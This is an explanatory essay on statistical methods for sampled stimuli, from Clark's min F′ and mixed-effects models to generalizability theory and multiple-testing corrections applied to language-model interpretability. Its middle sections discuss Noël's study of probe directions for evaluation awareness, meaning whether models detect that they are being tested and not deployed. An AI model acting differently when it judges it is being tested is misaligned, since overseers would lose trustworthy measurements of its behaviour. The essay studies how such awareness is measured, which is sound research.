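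Frossard and Renaud (2020) give a deliberately absurd example in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*. Many laboratories each choose some pictures of houses and landscapes and time how quickly people recognize the landscapes. They divide the pictures by whether the file size is an odd or even number of bytes. In every laboratory, one group of pictures will happen to be slightly easier than the other. With enough participants, a test that doesn't account for the sampling of pictures will show a significant difference almost everywhere, with faster recognition for odd sizes in half of the laboratories and for even sizes in the other half. Each difference is real for the pictures used but has nothing to do with file size.

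### By participant and by item

Psycholinguists traditionally compare conditions with an F statistic, which divides the variation between conditions by the variation they would expect from chance. Clark started from two versions of it. For F₁, researchers average each person's responses in each condition and estimate chance from differences between people. For F₂, they average over people to get one value per word and estimate chance from differences between words. F₁ ignores the sampling of words and F₂ ignores the sampling of people, so Clark combined them:

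**min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)**

To judge whether the result is significant, researchers also need its degrees of freedom, which depend on the amount of data:

**df = (F₁ + F₂)² / (F₁²/n₂ + F₂²/n₁)**

Here n₁ and n₂ are the degrees of freedom for chance variation in F₁ and F₂.

Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, discuss an invented data set in which eight people respond to eight words, four in each of two conditions. Responses are 22 milliseconds slower in one condition. These are the statistics that follow from their figures:

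| Statistic | Value | Needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ (by participant) | 7.41 | 5.59 |
| F₂ (by item) | 2.17 | 5.99 |
| min F′ | 1.68 | 5.12 |

The difference is consistent enough across people for F₁ to be significant, but with four words per condition it could easily come from the choice of words.

Because min F′ is always smaller than both F₁ and F₂, two significant results can combine into a non-significant one. If both are 6, min F′ is 3. Many researchers nevertheless accepted a result whenever F₁ and F₂ were each significant. Baayen and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, 1,000 at each of two sizes, and counted how often each test gave a significant result. A sound test should give one about 5% of the time.

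| Test | 8 people, 8 words | 20 people, 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| F₂ | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| F₁ and F₂ both significant | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Quasi-F, which min F′ approximates | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Mixed-effects model with a t-test | 8.8% | 5.5% |

Requiring both F₁ and F₂ to be significant is hardly better at avoiding false positives than using F₂ alone. However, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that min F′ misses too many effects when the words differ little from each other, or when the effect differs little from person to person.

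### Can matching replace the correction?

Clark's correction treats the words in each condition as a random sample, which is not how psycholinguists choose them. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen objected in 1999 that the right analysis depends on the design, including whether researchers have matched the items or rotated them across conditions. Schuurman (2011) summarizes their advice as using F₁ alone after careful matching or rotation, and min F′ otherwise. Requiring F₁ and F₂ to be significant separately is never justified.

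The objection is right about differences in difficulty. In a Latin square, every sentence appears in every condition, so a hard sentence slows reading equally in all of them. But the design doesn't remove differences between sentences in the size of the effect. If a comma helps readers a lot in the sentence about the painter and not at all in the one about the janitor, as it might, the average effect depends on which sentences the researcher wrote. F₁ can therefore show that commas help on average in these 20 sentences, but a conclusion about sentences in general needs an estimate of how much the effect varies between them.

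Matching different words is weaker still, because matched words can differ in difficulty, as Forster's experiment showed.

### Mixed-effects models

Most psycholinguists now use mixed-effects models, which handle people and items in one analysis. For an experiment with two types of word, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, build up a model of this form:

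**response = β₀ + P + I + (β₁ + P′)x + e**

The variable x is 0 for one type of word and 1 for the other, so β₁ is the average effect of word type. P is how much slower or faster than average a person is overall, and I is the corresponding difference for an item. P′ is how much the effect of word type on a person differs from the average effect. In their example, people respond 40 milliseconds faster to one type of word on average, but for one person the difference is 134 milliseconds. The remaining error is e. P and I are called random intercepts, and P′ is called a random slope. The analysis treats them as draws from normal distributions and estimates how widely each varies.

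Leaving out a slope that really varies produces too many false positives, just as ignoring the sampling of words does. Barr and colleagues therefore recommend including every random slope that the design allows. Frossard and Renaud find that a model can also be too complex to give reliable results, but they describe a case in which researchers retracted their 2015 study of makeup and hormones solely because its model had random intercepts without slopes.

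Like an ordinary regression, a mixed-effects model can include control variables, but the choice of variables can change the conclusion. Baayen and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on whether people recognize an invented word faster if they saw the same word earlier than if they saw only the word it derives from. In a simple model, people were significantly slower after seeing the same word (t = 2.13). When the researchers added the previous response time, the response to the earlier word and word frequency, and removed outliers, people were significantly faster (t = −2.64). The added variables are sensible, and the final result is more plausible. Still, someone who tried several models and reported only one could have chosen either conclusion.

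### One language model, many texts

A language model with fixed weights normally gives the same activations every time it processes a text, so an experiment on one model involves no sample of participants. The words, templates and framings are still samples. Suppose a researcher puts many pairs of words, such as "knife" and "spoon", into several sentence templates, and places each sentence in several framings. A suitable model for a unit's activation a is

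**a = b₀ + b₁x + (W + T + F) + (W′ + T′ + F′)x + e**

Here x is 1 for the weapon and 0 for the kitchen tool, and b₁ is the average effect of weapons. W, T and F are the amounts by which a word pair, a template and a framing raise the activation for both words equally. W′, T′ and F′ are the amounts by which they change the effect of weapons. The error e covers whatever is peculiar to a combination, such as one word in one template, rather than measurement noise, as it would with people.

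If every pair appears in every template and framing, W, T and F cancel out of the comparison. The variance of the estimate of b₁ is then

**V(W′)/pairs + V(T′)/templates + V(F′)/framings + 2V(e)/(pairs × templates × framings)**

where V stands for variance. Take an invented case with V(W′) = 1 and V(T′) = 0.16, and ignore framings and error. The standard error is the square root of the sum:

| Word pairs | Templates | Standard error |
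|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.14 |

Using a hundred times as many word pairs barely reduces the uncertainty, because it comes mainly from the four templates. An ordinary t-test that treats all 40,000 sentence pairs as independent would give a standard error that is far too small. With only one template, the researcher cannot distinguish T′ from b₁, so can draw conclusions only about that template.

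Random factors don't remove confounds. If some weapon words happen to be more frequent than their partners and others less frequent, the differences become part of W′ and average out over many pairs. But if the weapon word nearly always sounds more threatening than the kitchen tool word, the average effect of tone stays in b₁ however many pairs there are.

Conclusions about language models in general would also require a sample of models. Training involves chance, so trained copies of the same system can differ. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) uses mixed-effects models to compare systems across different training settings and test sentences, instead of comparing one trained copy of each.

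### Thirty-six pairs of framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much framings matter in research on evaluation awareness. Researchers often find a direction for evaluation awareness by running a model on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. They score the direction by how well it separates other texts labeled "testing" and "deployment", using AUROC, the probability that a random testing text has a higher value along the direction than a random deployment text. The final score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 in any layer.

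Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues found that this score rose with model size across 15 models (r = 0.60). Archit Manek found the opposite trend across 11 models. Each study used its own prompts.

Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that describe deployment, and paired each of the first six with each of the second, making 36 pairs. The task text was byte-identical in all of them. The main series was four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the scoring set had 400 texts. The table shows three results that share one evaluation framing, in which human supervisors are watching the session. The last column is the correlation with the logarithm of model size.

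| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the middle of a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models look more aware of tests than smaller ones with the agent framing, but less aware with the chat framing. Across all 36 pairs of framings, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

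The directions also depended much more on the framings than on the task texts. Directions from the same framings but different task texts were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings had an average similarity of only 0.37. A single task text was enough to recover almost the same direction as the full set. This is expected, because the same text appears under both framings and most of its contribution cancels in the subtraction. In Manek's materials, where the texts vary more, a direction from one item had a similarity of only 0.14.

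### Why more framings help and more texts don't

To find out where the differences in scores came from, Noël used generalizability theory, which divides the variance of a score among its sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices. In the main series, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

Different framings favor different models, and this interaction makes comparisons between models depend on the framing. The smallest model had the highest score under 11 of the 36 pairs of framings, and the largest under 14. A framing that raised every model's score by the same amount would not affect the comparisons.

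The generalizability coefficient measures how far differences between models would hold up with other framings and texts. It is 1 if they would hold up perfectly and 0 if they would not hold up at all:

**Eρ² = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × text)/n + V(rest)/(k × n)]**

Here k is the number of pairs of framings and n is the number of blocks of texts. For one pair and one block, the coefficient was 0.018. Hagmann and colleagues cite a convention under which reliability below 0.5 is poor.

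Noël's figures imply that V(model × framing) is about 47 times V(model) and that V(model × text) is about 3.5 times V(model). With one pair of framings and an unlimited number of texts, the coefficient would be 1 / (1 + 47), or 0.021. With unlimited framings and the four blocks of texts that Noël used, it would be about 1 / (1 + 3.5/4), or slightly over a half. Adding framings raises the coefficient more because it reduces the large model × framing term, whereas adding texts reduces only the small terms.

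Noël estimates that reaching a coefficient of 0.8 would take about nine pairs of framings if models differ as much as their published scores suggest. With the much smaller differences measured in the main series, no number of framings would reach 0.8 with that number of texts. An analysis that treats the two kinds of framing separately gives a requirement of 56 evaluation framings, so nine is optimistic.

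Undocumented details of the method also mattered. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fit a published description but differed in details such as which layers they included and whether they dropped blank tokens. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point, changing the invisible characters that mark line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

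### Are four models enough?

A correlation across four models is very uncertain. It must be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Only two of Noël's 36 correlations meet that threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce.

In reply, Noël split the scoring texts in half at random 20 times and calculated the trend for each pair of framings on each half. The trends on the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller number of texts. Noël concludes that the trend is a property of the framings and not noise. The test does rule out noise from the scoring texts, but both halves used the same four models, so a quirk of one model could still look like a trend with size. For example, a framing might consistently favor the 7B model for reasons unrelated to its size.

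Noël acknowledges that the coefficients rest on very little data and repeated the experiment with two more series:

| Series | Models | Range of r | Positive r | Variance due to model | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The coefficient for Qwen2.5 is slightly lower than before because Noël calculated it differently here to make the series comparable. In every series, framings could reverse the trend, and the interaction between model and framing was larger than the differences between models. The numbers varied widely, and Noël does not claim that they apply to other models.

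Noël may also have produced the variation by writing unusually diverse framings. Noël responds that both published correlations fall within the range from the 36 pairs, −0.99 to +0.94. This is weak evidence, because that range includes nearly every possible correlation and the published ones come from other models. A better check would be to collect the framings that different research groups use and cross those.

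The study gives strong evidence that comparing models using one pair of framings is unreliable. It leaves open whether larger models are more aware of tests. Most of the correlations were positive in all three series, which would fit a weak upward trend.

### Control tasks

A high probe score can also come from the probe or the scoring method instead of the property under test. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, such as the one Arora and colleagues later used, to check for this. In a study of parts of speech, for example, the researcher gives every word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as type 3 and "run" as type 1. A probe can get these labels right only by memorizing words. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is called its selectivity. A probe that scores 97% and 92% has a selectivity of 5 points, and one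 that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25. The real score of the second probe is lower, but it is better evidence about the model. (This is different from the selectivity of a unit.)

The directions in Noël's study come from subtracting averages and not from training on the scoring texts, so memorization isn't the main concern. Noël therefore adapted the control. Manek's direction is the average difference between the activations a and b for two versions of each of 204 questions. Noël gave each difference a random sign s, either +1 or −1:

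**d = (s₁(a₁ − b₁) + s₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + sₙ(aₙ − bₙ)) / n**

A consistent difference between the two versions now cancels out on average, so the direction should carry no information about evaluation. Noël repeated this 200 times for each of four models in each of two prompt formats. These control directions scored, on average, between 70% and 116% of the published score. The published score was at least two standard deviations above the control for one model in one format and for two other models in the other format, so no model passed in both.

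Meaningless directions score so well partly because the two kinds of scoring text look so different. The testing texts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment texts are requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, much as Devbunova's probe could succeed by detecting format. The scoring method also accepts a difference of either sign and takes the best of 24 to 36 layers, so even a random direction has many chances to score well.

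Chaudhary's upward trend partly holds up against this criticism. Subtracting the advantage from choosing the best layer reduced the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56, but Noël could not run the stricter test with random signs on those 15 models.

### Testing thousands of units

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found areas whose activity seemed to track the task. They had tested many small areas of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models often has the same problem.

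Gemma 3 4B has 87,040 units in its layer outputs. If none of them responded to a property, a test at the 5% level would still be expected to find 4,352 that seemed to. There are several remedies:

- **Bonferroni correction:** divide the significance level by the number of tests. For Gemma, a unit would need a p-value below 0.0000006. This makes even one false discovery unlikely but misses many weak effects.
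- **Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:** limit the expected share of false discoveries. To limit it to 10% among 1,000 units, sort the p-values and find the last one that is no larger than 0.0001 times its rank. If that is the 200th, keep the first 200 units and expect up to 20 of them to be false.
- **Permutation:** swap the two conditions at random within each pair of sentences, record the largest difference in any unit, and repeat this many times. A unit passes if its real difference is larger than 95% of these maximums. This also works when units are correlated, as they usually are.

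All three depend on counting the texts correctly. A researcher who has sentences from four templates and wants to generalize to other templates should swap the conditions for a whole template at once. There are only 16 ways to do this, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/16 however many sentences there are, which accurately reflects how little four templates can show.

### Choosing and evaluating on the same texts

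Effects also look too large when researchers use the same texts to choose a unit and to measure its response. Suppose 10,000 independent units respond only to random differences between texts, and a researcher compares 50 texts in each condition. The unit with the largest positive difference will typically show an effect of almost 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large, even though its expected effect on new texts is zero.

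The standard remedy is to choose units using one set of texts and evaluate them on another, preferably one with different templates, framings or sources. Fomin similarly tested probes on datasets not used to train them.

Choices about the analysis can be biased in the same way. Noël originally recommended leaving out the first and last layers because this seemed to make comparisons between models more reliable. Noël had chosen this rule by looking at the outcome it was supposed to improve, and then tested it on framings that had played no part in the choice. The estimated change in the coefficient ranged from −0.28 to +0.24, so Noël withdrew the recommendation.

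### Patterns in untrained networks

Researchers can also run their whole analysis on a network that can't have learned the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this with copies of BERT whose weights are random. Some of their activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews, and a probe predicted that sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the individual correlations but not the probe's success, because random weights still pass on information about which words a review contains.

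The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. If T is the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and B is the number of random networks, then

**p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)**

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, which is just below 0.05.

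The paper applies this test with 100 random networks in each of three experiments:

| Property | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | BERT | Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
| Location of a place from its name | Pythia-160M | The final layers were clearly better |

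The film review results show that this probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment, since much of the information is available from the words alone. They don't show that BERT fails to represent it. For place names, the test measured what Pythia's layers added to its trained word embeddings, because the random networks kept those embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

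Different comparisons rule out different explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The method finds a pattern for any labels |
| Fully random weights | The architecture and the input words are enough |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The embeddings already contain the information |
| Partly trained network | The pattern was already there earlier in training |

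Comparing a trained network with a random one does not rule out confounds in the stimuli. The trained network can represent text length, format or tone much better than the random one, so a probe that detects format could easily pass this test.

Better statistics also can't help researchers choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and considers it a deeper problem than random error. For example, when a model has a backup head, a circuit with the main head and a circuit with the backup can both reproduce the model's behavior. More prompts of the same kind would only confirm both circuits, but disabling the heads separately and then together would show that the model has two routes to the answer.
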